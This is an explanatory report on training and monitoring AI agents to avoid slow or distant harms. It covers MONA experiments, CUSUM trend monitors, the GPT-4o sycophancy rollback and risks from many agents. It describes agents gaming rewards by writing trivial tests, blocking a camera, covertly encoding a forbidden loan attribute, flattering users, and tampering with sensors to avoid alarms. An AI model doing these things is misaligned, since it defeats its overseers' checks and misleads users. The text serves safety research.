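MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Google DeepMind published in January 2025, is the closest experimental test of pairing a short-sighted agent with a separate source of foresight. Farquhar and colleagues used that foresight mostly to tell the agent which actions would be useful later, not which would do harm, so their results apply to harm monitors only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for penalties, because a penalty for predicted harm and MONA's approval both enter training as a number attached to the present action.

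### Two sources of foresight

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training looks for the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards on later steps. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In ordinary training, an agent tries many early actions and learns to repeat those that lead to higher reward later, even if nobody understands why they do. In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues call this "foresight-via-optimization". They call MONA's alternative "foresight-via-reward", because an early action gets credit for later benefits only if the overseer expects them.

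The change to the training program is small. After collecting complete runs, the program cuts them into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and trains as usual.

The approval can come from a person, a hand-written rule, another language model or a research team that spends weeks on the question. It must not depend on what happened after the action, which rules out step-by-step scores derived from the final result. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, the co-author Rohin Shah suggested relaxing this rule for agents that use a computer by letting the overseer see the immediate result of each click, to avoid silly mistakes. In the aquifer example, the overseer could look at tonight's water level before judging today's pumping, but could not wait to see whether the salt came.

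Rewarding individual steps is not enough to make training myopic. David Lindner, another co-author, explained in a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that developers who reward a model's reasoning step by step typically still train it to maximise the sum of those rewards. To separate the effect of myopic training from that of step-by-step feedback, the main experiments gave the ordinary agent and the MONA agent the same feedback, but passed later rewards back to earlier steps only when training the ordinary agent.

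### An agent that writes its own tests

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, on 649 programming problems. Each problem had two steps:

1. The agent read the problem and wrote ten tests, each consisting of an input and the expected output. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness. Its instructions did not ask whether the tests covered the whole problem.
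2. The agent wrote the program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

The first score had a tenth of the weight of the second. The researchers measured real performance on 500 further problems, using tests that played no part in training. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

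The exploit is to write tests that are correct but trivial. Suppose the agent's program would pass seven out of ten demanding tests, or all ten trivial ones. If both sets are valid and correct, they earn the same reward in the test-writing step. Ordinary training also credits that step with the fraction of tests the program later passes, so the trivial tests earn 0.3 more. MONA ignores this later score when it trains the test-writing step, so neither set has an advantage.

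After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's program sorted it. Returning the list unchanged earned slightly more reward than sorting it because the program was eight characters shorter and there was a length penalty. In ten runs of each method, the MONA agents scored lower than the ordinary agents on the tests they wrote themselves but higher on separate tests. The MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training but did not learn to prefer them.

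Filan asked why the MONA agent did not drift towards trivial tests if they received the same reward as good ones. Lindner thought that the model scoring the tests probably scored thorough ones somewhat higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The short horizon removed the incentive to write trivial tests, but the agent may have written good ones because the scorer favoured them. A harm monitor's estimate likewise needs to favour the safer action, because a short horizon alone gives the agent no incentive either to cause distant harm or to avoid it.

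MONA did not prevent exploits that need only one step. In the second step, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The length penalty removed any reward advantage from doing this, but that fix was specific to the task.

### Blocking the camera

The second experiment used a simulation to study longer plans. In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a four-by-four grid has to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two boxes into the hole. A run lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5, which is less than the reward for the second box.

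Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. Blocking the camera doesn't help that policy, so the agent gets no approval for it. They then varied the training horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, agents began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the exploit took few steps and eventually from nearly everywhere. When the researchers changed the environment so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the exploit appeared only at longer horizons. But a designer does not normally know how many steps the shortest exploit takes.

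The researchers also added random errors to the approval. With large errors, the one-step agent often failed at the task, but a longer horizon compensated by letting the agent discover more for itself. The minimum horizon for good behaviour therefore rose, while the horizon at which the exploit appeared hardly changed. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked with noisy approval, and that the noise did much less damage than Lindner had expected. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task but exploited the camera less than with very noisy approval, so a very poor estimate can be less safe than none.

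Random errors are a mild test. Lindner called them "pretty benign" because they are unlikely to favour the sequence of actions that makes up an exploit. Consistent bias could favour it, and Lindner described the effect of such bias as an open question. Harm forecasts are prone to consistent bias; for example, a salt forecaster trained on data without salt is wrong in the same direction every day.

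A shorter horizon is not always safer or less capable, either. Lindner gave an example with two paths, whose rewards are roughly:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper path | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower path | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path, and one that looks three steps ahead takes the upper path again. Because of cases like this, the team found no set of assumptions they were happy with that gave a strong guarantee.

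A further test started with a neural network that already blocked the camera every time and trained it with PPO. MONA training removed this behaviour, which shows that a short horizon can do more than keep an agent from ever trying the exploit.

### When approval depends on outcomes

The most important result for harm monitors comes from a third experiment, in which an agent summarised a loan application and then used its summary to decide on the loan. The agent was not allowed to use one personal characteristic that predicted the "correct" decision in the training data. Under ordinary training, it learned to pass this information to itself through the summary without stating it openly. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without the information.

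Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the source of the approval. A frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the approval was that decision's score. The exploit returned even though the agent still optimised one step at a time. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to word summaries in a way that swayed the frozen model.

The experiments vary the optimisation horizon and the source of approval separately. Comparing MONA with ordinary training shows the effect of the horizon when the feedback is the same. The comparison between the two sources of approval shows that a short horizon is not enough to prevent the exploit, because a reward that includes information about outcomes can reintroduce it.

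Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to obtain approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Each has an equivalent for the aquifer:

| Source of the approval | Equivalent harm estimate |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | A hydrologist predicts the damage if a hydrologist ran the pumps from tomorrow |
| The overseer predicts the action's value if the agent carries on | A hydrologist predicts the damage with the agent still in charge |
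| A more powerful predictor does this for the overseer | A prediction market or a research team forecasts the damage |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | A simulator calculates the damage under the hydrologist's pumping |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | A simulator calculates the damage under the agent's own pumping |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Sensors measure the damage after the agent's own pumping |

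The main experiments with language models used the second source. The frozen model in the loan experiment is an example of the fourth. The sixth recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

Most of the harm estimators described earlier learn from outcomes. A value function that an operator keeps updating by temporal-difference learning on the agent's own experience belongs near the bottom of the table. A forecaster trained on records from other aquifers and then frozen is safer, since it never learns from the results of this agent's actions. But it has still learned which situations come before low readings, whatever caused those readings.

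Filan pointed out that this is dangerous when the overseer can tell that an action will lead to a good score but not that it does so by bad means. An overseer who does not notice the scheme has no reason to approve its first step, and one who fully understands the scheme will reject it. Lindner thought a person who imagines the future was unlikely to foresee the score but miss the bad means, though Lindner agreed that a prediction market could. An outcome-trained value function does so by construction, because it outputs a predicted total with no account of how the total comes about.

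Suppose the pump controller can move a salt sensor into fresher water, which lowers its reward by 0.1, and then pump high without the sensor recording salt. If the training records include sensors moved in this way, an accurate forecast of recorded harm falls from 54.7 to 0 as soon as the sensor moves. A penalty on total predicted harm would then reward even a fully myopic agent for moving it. A hydrologist who saw no reason for the move would leave the forecast at 54.7. Giving the agent no credit for reducing predicted harm would remove this reward, but if the sensor moved for some other reason, the agent could then pump high without a penalty.

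The comparison with MONA is also reassuring in one respect. Approval can reward any action that seems useful, while a penalty that gives no credit for reducing harm can only take reward away. The agent can therefore gain from deceiving the monitor only by avoiding penalties, so it has fewer deceptions worth attempting.

But an overseer who avoids using outcomes altogether can miss slow damage. Someone who has never heard of salt entering an aquifer will not predict it, though they would learn of the danger from records of ruined wells. One compromise is to train the forecaster on past cases, have experts check which inputs it relies on, and freeze it before the agent's training begins. None of the MONA experiments tests this.

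### Heath's reproduction with learned approval

Real overseers make mistakes, and at scale the overseer would probably be a trained model. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval in that experiment with approval from two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action came from a run with the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it came from a run with the exploit. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

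| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows confirm the published figures, but they come from result files that DeepMind released, not from a fresh training run. The third row is new. Its agent never used the exploit, but it also did not do the task in about 88% of cases.

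Heath trained for only 768 to 3,072 steps, and 1,536 steps is about 31 full-length episodes. Most settings had a single training run. An agent that has learned almost nothing cannot block a camera and then move two boxes, so the 0% result is weak evidence that the learned approval was safe. Heath acknowledges this and adds that longer training could bring back either the intended behaviour or the exploit.

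The classifiers were also trained on runs labelled by whether they contained the exploit. A real harm monitor would lack those labels, since MONA is meant to prevent exploits that overseers cannot recognise. A more relevant test would train the classifiers only on recorded reward, without labels for the camera trick, and give the agent the full million steps.

### What MONA costs and where agent training is heading

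Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which were still weak and used where little was at stake. MONA's drawback is that the agent does not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot appreciate. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Filan doubted the example because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program on the judgements of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass that amateur. Lindner expected agents trained with MONA to be able to perform well above their overseer's level, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they would not have thought of.

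Lindner advises designers to choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that nobody could reverse. This advice suits sudden harm better than slow harm. A day of high pumping easily meets the condition when the aquifer is full, so the approval itself has to account for damage that builds up.

The evidence also comes from tasks the researchers built to make exploits easy to find. In another task, left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled on honest competition under both methods, so the comparison was inconclusive. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had found it too hard at the time to train language models over many steps. Shah later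 wrote that the core team had moved on to other work.

As of early December 2026, Heath's study appears to be the only published follow-up experiment, and nobody appears to have published a test of MONA on a larger language model. The evidence on the central comparison between approval based on predictions and approval based on outcomes therefore comes from one two-step task with a small model from 2024.

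Developers of AI agents have been working on better ways to learn from outcomes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines the field's core methods as those that change how an outcome-based signal is spread across actions. *ProCredit* (2026) runs a task's acceptance checks on intermediate states during training and credits each turn with the progress it made. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, this method gave the highest completion rate at three model sizes, and reducing the credit for early turns made the results worse. An overseer's predictions would have to compete with this measured progress as a training signal.

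Scoring each step with a learned model does not avoid the problem either. *My FAULT* (2026) warns that learned step rewards are prone to reward hacking. It takes the opposite approach to MONA by keeping the final outcome as the trusted signal and limiting how much credit the step scores can add.

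## Monitoring trends from outside the agent

Most of the designs so far feed a harm estimate into the agent's choices or its training. A trend monitor instead measures outcomes in the world, such as the water level in test wells, and looks for slow change. It can reveal damage that no forecaster learned to predict, but only after the change has begun and only if it affects something people measure.

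### What the monitor records and how it affects the agent

A monitor for the aquifer might record how much the stock of water falls each day and how much salt is in test wells near the coast. A monitor for a chatbot might record the share of conversations that show signs of a particular harm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as change-point detection, which aims to detect quickly, and with few false alarms, when a stream of data departs from its usual pattern. The change may come from the users, the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves or its rules for refusing requests, so an alarm does not identify the cause.

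After an alarm, the operator can change the agent's limits, for example by capping pumping at 5 units a day. The operator could also penalize the agent for each day of high pumping. Pausing the agent is quicker but requires another way to run the pumps. Retraining is usually slower, and it can give the agent new incentives.

### Detecting a slow fall with CUSUM

Suppose the monitor estimates each day's fall in the stock from flow meters and rain gauges, with a random error whose standard deviation is 20 units. High pumping lowers the stock by 10 units a day, but the error makes it appear to rise on about 31% of days. If the monitor raised an alarm only when a single day's estimated fall exceeded 60 units, or three standard deviations, it would take 161 days on average to detect high pumping, but the salt arrives on day 60.

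The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, combines evidence from many days:

1. Start a running total S at 0.
2. Each day, take the measured fall x and subtract the normal fall, which is 0 under low pumping. Then subtract a reference value, here 5.
3. Add the result to S. If S is now negative, reset it to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when S exceeds the alarm level, here 100.

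With a normal fall of 0, the update is

S ← max(0, S + x − 5)

For example, five days of high pumping might give:

| Day | Measured fall | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 17 |
| 2 | −15 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | 26 |
| 4 | 8 | 29 |
| 5 | 14 | 38 |

Without the reference value, random errors would carry the sum further and further from 0 even if nothing had changed. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best reference value is half the shift the monitor should detect. For independent, normally distributed errors, this value detects the shift fastest on average for a given rate of false alarms.

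An approximation by David Siegmund gives the average number of days until an alarm. With the reference value k and the alarm level h measured in standard deviations of the noise, it is

days ≈ (e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²)

Here k = 5/20 = 0.25 and h = 100/20 = 5, which gives one false alarm in about 142 days. Subtracting the true shift of 10/20 = 0.5 from k gives −0.25, and with that value the formula gives a detection time of about 17 days. This leaves 43 days before the salt arrives. If the operator switches to low pumping then, the aquifer keeps about 430 of its 600 spare units.

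A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection:

| Alarm level | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect high pumping | Days left before the salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 | 8 | 52 |
| 100 | 142 | 17 | 43 |
| 172 | 1,000 | 31 | 29 |

If the town needs four weeks to arrange another water supply, an alarm level of 172 leaves one day to spare on average, so the alarm would often come too late. An alarm level of 100 leaves about 15 days to spare.

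CUSUM also estimates that the change began on the day after S was last 0. In the five-day example, the estimate is day 3, which is two days late. The operator can compare the estimated date with a log of changes to the agent.

Very slow damage is harder to recognise. If the stock fell by only 2 units a day, an alarm would come after 78 days on average. A false alarm would come after 142 days on average even if nothing was wrong, so the operator could easily dismiss the real alarm as false.

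These figures apply when each day's error is independent of the last. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to give one false alarm in 200 observations gives one in 38 when successive readings have a correlation of 0.5. Wet and dry spells could cause this kind of correlation in an aquifer's readings. The usual remedy is to model the normal pattern and apply CUSUM to the differences between the model's predictions and the readings.

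### When the baseline already includes the harm

Normal conditions can be hard to define. At the water treatment plant that Janjua and colleagues studied, the river froze in winter, and melting snow brought murky water in spring. Sensors gradually got dirty, and their readings changed after operators cleaned them. A monitor with a fixed baseline might raise an alarm every spring or mistake a dirty sensor for a slow trend. But updating the baseline constantly can hide real damage. If the monitor defined "normal" as the average of the last 30 days, a steady fall of 10 units a day would look normal within a month.

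The damage may also begin before anyone sets a baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this problem in dialogues with language models. A decline began at the first turn, so the records used to define normal behaviour already included it. In one test, no configuration had a detection rate above 6.7%.

Detection was still unreliable when the researchers removed this background decline and left only the drift they had scheduled. They developed their rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule on a different measure flagged 11 and 16 of the drifting dialogues, but also 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues without drift. An operator who replaces the model may therefore need to set the monitor's thresholds again.

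### Delayed harm and tipping points

Like a veto, a trend monitor has to react before the last chance to prevent the harm, so it must measure something that changes early enough. If salt reached the wells two weeks after the stock fell to 400 units, a monitor that measured only salt would have nothing to detect until day 74, even though the water level starts to change on day 1.

If the stock has a tipping point, the operator also needs to know roughly where it is. CUSUM detects that the stock is falling but not how far it can safely fall. If salt actually entered at 800 units, it would do so on day 20, only three days after the average alarm. When the tipping point is uncertain, the operator has to respond to early alarms or leave a large reserve.

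Long delays also make it harder to identify the cause. By the time the salt appears, the operator may have changed the pumping schedule, the software and the sensors. Once the aquifer has passed its tipping point, reducing pumping brings no improvement, so the operator could wrongly conclude that pumping was not the cause.

### Finding the cause by holding back a change

A drought would set off the same alarm as high pumping. The most direct way to separate such causes is to withhold a change from a randomly chosen group for a long time and compare that group with everyone else. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how platforms such as Facebook, which run thousands of experiments a day, keep a holdout group that receives none of the tested changes. Comparing this group with other users shows the cumulative effect of all the changes. Facebook also showed some users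 no ads for nine years, and the study found no significant difference in welfare between them and other users.

A holdout group is a practical baseline for measuring an AI system's influence on people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines this influence as the difference between how people's preferences develop with the system and how they would have developed without it. Users in the holdout group show approximately how preferences would have developed without the system. The comparison measures the size of the influence, but someone still has to judge whether it is good or bad.

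This method needs a comparison group, which a town with one aquifer doesn't have, although a region with 40 similar aquifers could keep pumping low in ten of them. The group that receives the change may suffer irreversible harm before the result is clear. Effects that arise only from the combined actions of several agents can reach both groups, so the comparison can miss them.

### How Google measured the long-run effect of advertising

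Google's search advertising team used long-running experiments to study a slow harm to its own business. Showing more ads brings in more money at first, but users may learn to ignore ads if the ones they see are poor. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why a long A/B test, which gives two random groups different versions of a product, is not enough to measure this learning. The immediate effect of showing more ads is usually much larger than the learned effect, and it varies with the season and other updates to the system, so even small variations can hide the learning.

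Their solution was to give both groups the same treatment again:

1. Before the experiment, both groups saw the same ads, which checked that they were comparable.
2. For several months, one group saw the changed ads and the other saw the usual ones.
3. Afterwards, both groups saw the same ads again. Any remaining difference in behaviour came from what users had learned during the previous months.

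This design gives no result until the treatment ends, so the team added another comparison. Each day, they showed the changed ads to a fresh random sample of users who had nearly always seen the usual ones. They compared this sample with the group that had seen the changed ads all along. Both saw the same kind of ads that day, so the difference again reflected learning, and the team could follow it as it developed. (The experiments identified users by browser cookies.)

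Across ten changes to the system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, roughly along an exponential curve:

change after t days ≈ final change × (1 − e^(−rt))

The learning rate r was about the same for all ten. If half the change happened in the first 30 days, for example, seven-eighths would have happened by day 90, so a three-month study could give a good estimate of the final effect.

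The team then built a model to predict the long-run effect from short-run measures. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads users had previously seen or clicked drove the change. The team measured quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. Each data point required a study of about three months, so the team had very little data and preferred simple, interpretable models. The model could predict the effects of many changes to the ads system, but changes to the page's design were much harder to model.

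These results led Google to change its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. They also led it to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar design that LinkedIn used later.

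Google's study shows that a company can measure slow changes in behaviour and act on them, even when short-run results point the other way. But Google was measuring users' willingness to click on ads, which it had a financial reason to protect. The experiments also could not measure effects on advertisers or publishers, because Google divided only users into groups.

### How short-term feedback misled OpenAI

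In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

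Before release, offline tests found no major problem, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward signal. If users tend to approve of flattery, both training and testing will favour it. A more independent measure might have been whether users later regretted their decisions.

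OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear from early usage and feedback, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring after release worked quickly here because the change was sudden and obvious. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each of 20 updates, each version might have looked normal compared with the last.

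OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good. These changes give testers' warnings more weight, but they do not measure what happens to users over months.

### Tracking harm in real conversations

Several 2026 studies measured changes in AI conversations over longer periods. The largest, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe form, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

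The trend analysis used the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Rated conversations are not typical, so this figure does not describe Claude's traffic as a whole.

Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause of the increase. More conversations concerned high-risk subjects such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but the releases alone would not fully explain a rise that took months. Users may have become more willing to reveal their vulnerability, or more vulnerable users may have started giving ratings. Keeping a random group of users on the older models could have helped separate the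 models' effect from changes in who used them.

In a controlled study by Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), *When Chatbots Accommodate*, 110 participants talked each week for four weeks to a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 that remembered earlier sessions. Over the four weeks, the chatbot gradually asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, it set boundaries or referred users elsewhere more often, and pushed back less. A test of single replies would miss these changes, but the study does not show whether they harmed the participants.

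Counts of reported incidents can also mislead. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched an OECD database for cases in the United States where chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and entries that combined several stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. A monitor that counted entries would have shown a nearly tenfold increase, much of which reflected repeated coverage.

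Trends in one service may not hold in another. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that the average number of user messages per conversation rose by about half in Microsoft's Bing Copilot but fell slightly in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. The study tracked use rather than harm, but a harm monitor that relied on one group of users would have the same problem.

### How a monitor can change the agent's incentives

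An agent has little reason to influence a monitor if the monitor's readings never affect its reward. But an alarm that leads to a pumping limit reduces the agent's future income. Suppose an alarm in 17 days would reduce that income by 1 a day from then on. Ignoring the salt, preventing the alarm is worth about 84 today to an agent with γ = 0.99 but only 0.11 to an agent with γ = 0.8. The day before the alarm, preventing it is worth 4 even at γ = 0.8, so the agent could gain by tampering with a sensor if that cost less than 4. An agent with γ = 0 has no such incentive.

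Retraining can restore a long horizon even for a fully myopic agent. Suppose the developer tries three versions of the pump controller every three months and keeps the one with the smallest measured fall in the stock. One version happens to draw from wells far from the sensors, so its measured fall is the smallest and the developer keeps it. No version planned to deceive the monitor, but the developer has selected for deception over a three-month horizon. Repeating this selection resembles the policy iteration described earlier.

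After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Developers have an understandable reason to do this, since it could discourage flattery that users soon tire of. But it could also reward a model for making users easier to satisfy.

Collecting fresh feedback may not correct this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that people whose preferences an AI system has changed may simply ask for more of the same when developers retrain it. Ratings of Claude suggest that this concern is realistic. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, often because they expressed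 regret.

A safer response to an alarm is to find the cause of the harm and correct the rule that led to it. If heavy pumping is draining the aquifer, the developer can raise the charge for water without rewarding the agent for better sensor readings. The developer can also reserve some test wells and never use their readings to train or select a controller. If the other sensors show a recovery but the reserved wells do not, the controller may have learned to avoid detection. But if the developer keeps retraining until the reserved wells also show a recovery, those wells no longer provide an independent check.

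## Monitoring the combined effects of many agents

The designs so far have mostly dealt with a single agent, but many agents may draw on the same resource. If each does a little damage, every monitor can correctly report that its own agent's damage is small while the resource runs out. Preventing this requires someone who can measure the total damage and limit it.

### Fifty agents on one aquifer

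Suppose 50 pump controllers share the aquifer. Rain adds 5 units a day, so each agent's share of the recharge is 0.1 units, but each pumps 0.3. Each agent's monitor assumes that the other 49 pump only their shares, so it predicts that the stock will fall by 0.2 units a day. With 600 spare units, the salt would then arrive in 3,000 days, or more than eight years. At γ = 0.99, damage of 100 at that distance has a discounted value of less than a billionth, which is too small to trigger a veto or penalty. But together the agents lower the stock by 10 units a day, so the salt arrives on day 60.

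The running total used earlier detected damage that a single agent did in many small steps. Keeping a separate total for each agent does not help here, because each has overdrawn only 12 units by day 60.

Giving each monitor accurate information about the other agents doesn't solve the problem either. The monitor would correctly forecast the salt for day 60. But if its agent gave up the extra water while the other 49 kept pumping it, the salt would arrive only about a day later. If the salt can enter at any time of day, this delay reduces the discounted damage by about 0.7. The agent's extra income over the 60 days, a fiftieth of the total, is worth about 0.9, so even an agent that counted the damage to everyone would keep pumping. All 50 would therefore keep pumping, and together they would do 54.7 in damage for 45.3 in income.

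One agent's effect is also nearly impossible to detect in the water level. Suppose an analyst compares days when an agent overdraws with days when it does not. The number of days needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

Here σ is the daily noise, δ is the effect on the stock, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With noise of 20 units, detecting one agent's 0.2 units takes about 157,000 days in each group, or 430 years. The combined effect of 10 units is 50 times larger, so detecting it takes a 2,500th as many days, about 63 in each group. That is still slightly too long here, though the CUSUM method described earlier took 17 days on average because it allows occasional false alarms.

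Flow meters on the pumps would measure each agent's contribution directly. If each meter had an independent daily error of 0.05 units, the error in the total would be about 0.35 units. But if all 50 meters had the same fault and read 0.05 units too low, the total would be 2.5 units too low, which would hide a quarter of the overdraft.

### When agents fail together

In the aquifer example, the harms simply add up. Agents that run on the same model can also fail at the same time, or react to one another in ways that increase the harm. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve, model both effects in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. One of their applications is a fleet of trading and customer-service agents that share a model and a payment system.

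In their basic model, each agent's harm is the sum of two parts. One is a common shock of size M, such as a faulty model update, which strikes every agent at once with probability p. The other is individual harm, which averages μ and is independent across agents. Nagaraj and Lee measure joint risk by expected shortfall, the average harm per agent in the worst cases. If the worst cases are a fraction 1 − τ of all cases, and the shock is no more common than that, the expected shortfall of a very large fleet is

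Mp/(1 − τ) + μ

In their example, a common shock of size M = 1 occurs with probability p = 3%, individual harms average out to μ = 0.15, and the expected shortfall is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. The shock is present in three-fifths of those cases, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an ordinary average of 0.18. Adding agents does not reduce the 0.75, but without the common shock the expected shortfall would approach 0.15 as agents are added.

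Using several models would help. If the fleet were split equally among five models with independent faults, the same calculation would give about 0.38, although the ordinary average would still be 0.18. A monitor that tracked only average harm would miss this difference.

Routine checks can also miss the danger because controls may weaken just when agents become more harmful. During an attack on the shared model, for example, more agents might attempt bad transfers while human reviewers are overwhelmed. Nagaraj and Lee propose a containment-mismatch index, which is the harm agents could do under given conditions minus the harm controls could stop or reverse. In one illustration, the index rises from −1.2 in normal conditions to +1.6 under stress, so the same fleet goes from well contained to poorly contained.

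### When agents affect one another

A fault can also start in one agent and spread. Nagaraj and Lee multiply the average number of agents that each agent can reach by the chance that a fault passes along each link. If this branching ratio, β, is below 1, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, a large outbreak can reach a share S of the fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

At β = 2, this is about 80%. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups would limit the outbreak to about 20% if it began in only one group.

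Harm can spread between agents through persuasion as well as through shared passwords and software. For example, a compromised agent may persuade another to make a harmful transfer. If technical links contribute 0.8 to the branching ratio and persuasion contributes 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet. An operator who checked only the technical links would wrongly conclude that outbreaks would stay small.

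Agents may also copy one another even when none of them has a fault. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the average harm done by the others. The fleet's average harm is then multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), which doubles it at λ = 0.5. If agents copy more under stress, with λ rising from 0.1 to 0.6, average harm rises from 0.17 to 0.38. Diversifying the models does not remove this risk, because agents running on different models can still copy one another.

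Early evidence on copying is mixed. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models did a trading task originally given to finance professionals. The models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. But models instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when that was profitable. No experiment has yet tested whether copying increases under stress.

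Nagaraj and Lee's models use illustrative numbers, not estimates for real fleets. Nagaraj and Lee warn that fleet-wide data cannot show which mechanism is causing harm, because a shared fault, a spreading fault and copying can all make harm rise across many agents at once. One way to tell these mechanisms apart would be to change which agents can communicate and see whether the pattern changes.

### A classification of systemic risks

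Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, sort 17 risks into seven categories. Each has an equivalent for the aquifer:

| Category | What can go wrong | Aquifer equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Agents communicate too little, or in ways nobody can control | No agent knows how much the others pump |
| Start-up | An early mistake spreads and persists | Every agent copies one faulty reading |
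| Limit | Behaviour settles into a harmful pattern, such as herding | All the agents settle on the same high rate |
| Exit | Agents lose trust and leave the system | Farms disconnect their meters |
| Coalition-building | Groups form that harm the rest, for example by colluding | A few large users keep water prices high |
| Resource management | Agents overuse a resource or share it unfairly | Fifty agents drain the aquifer |
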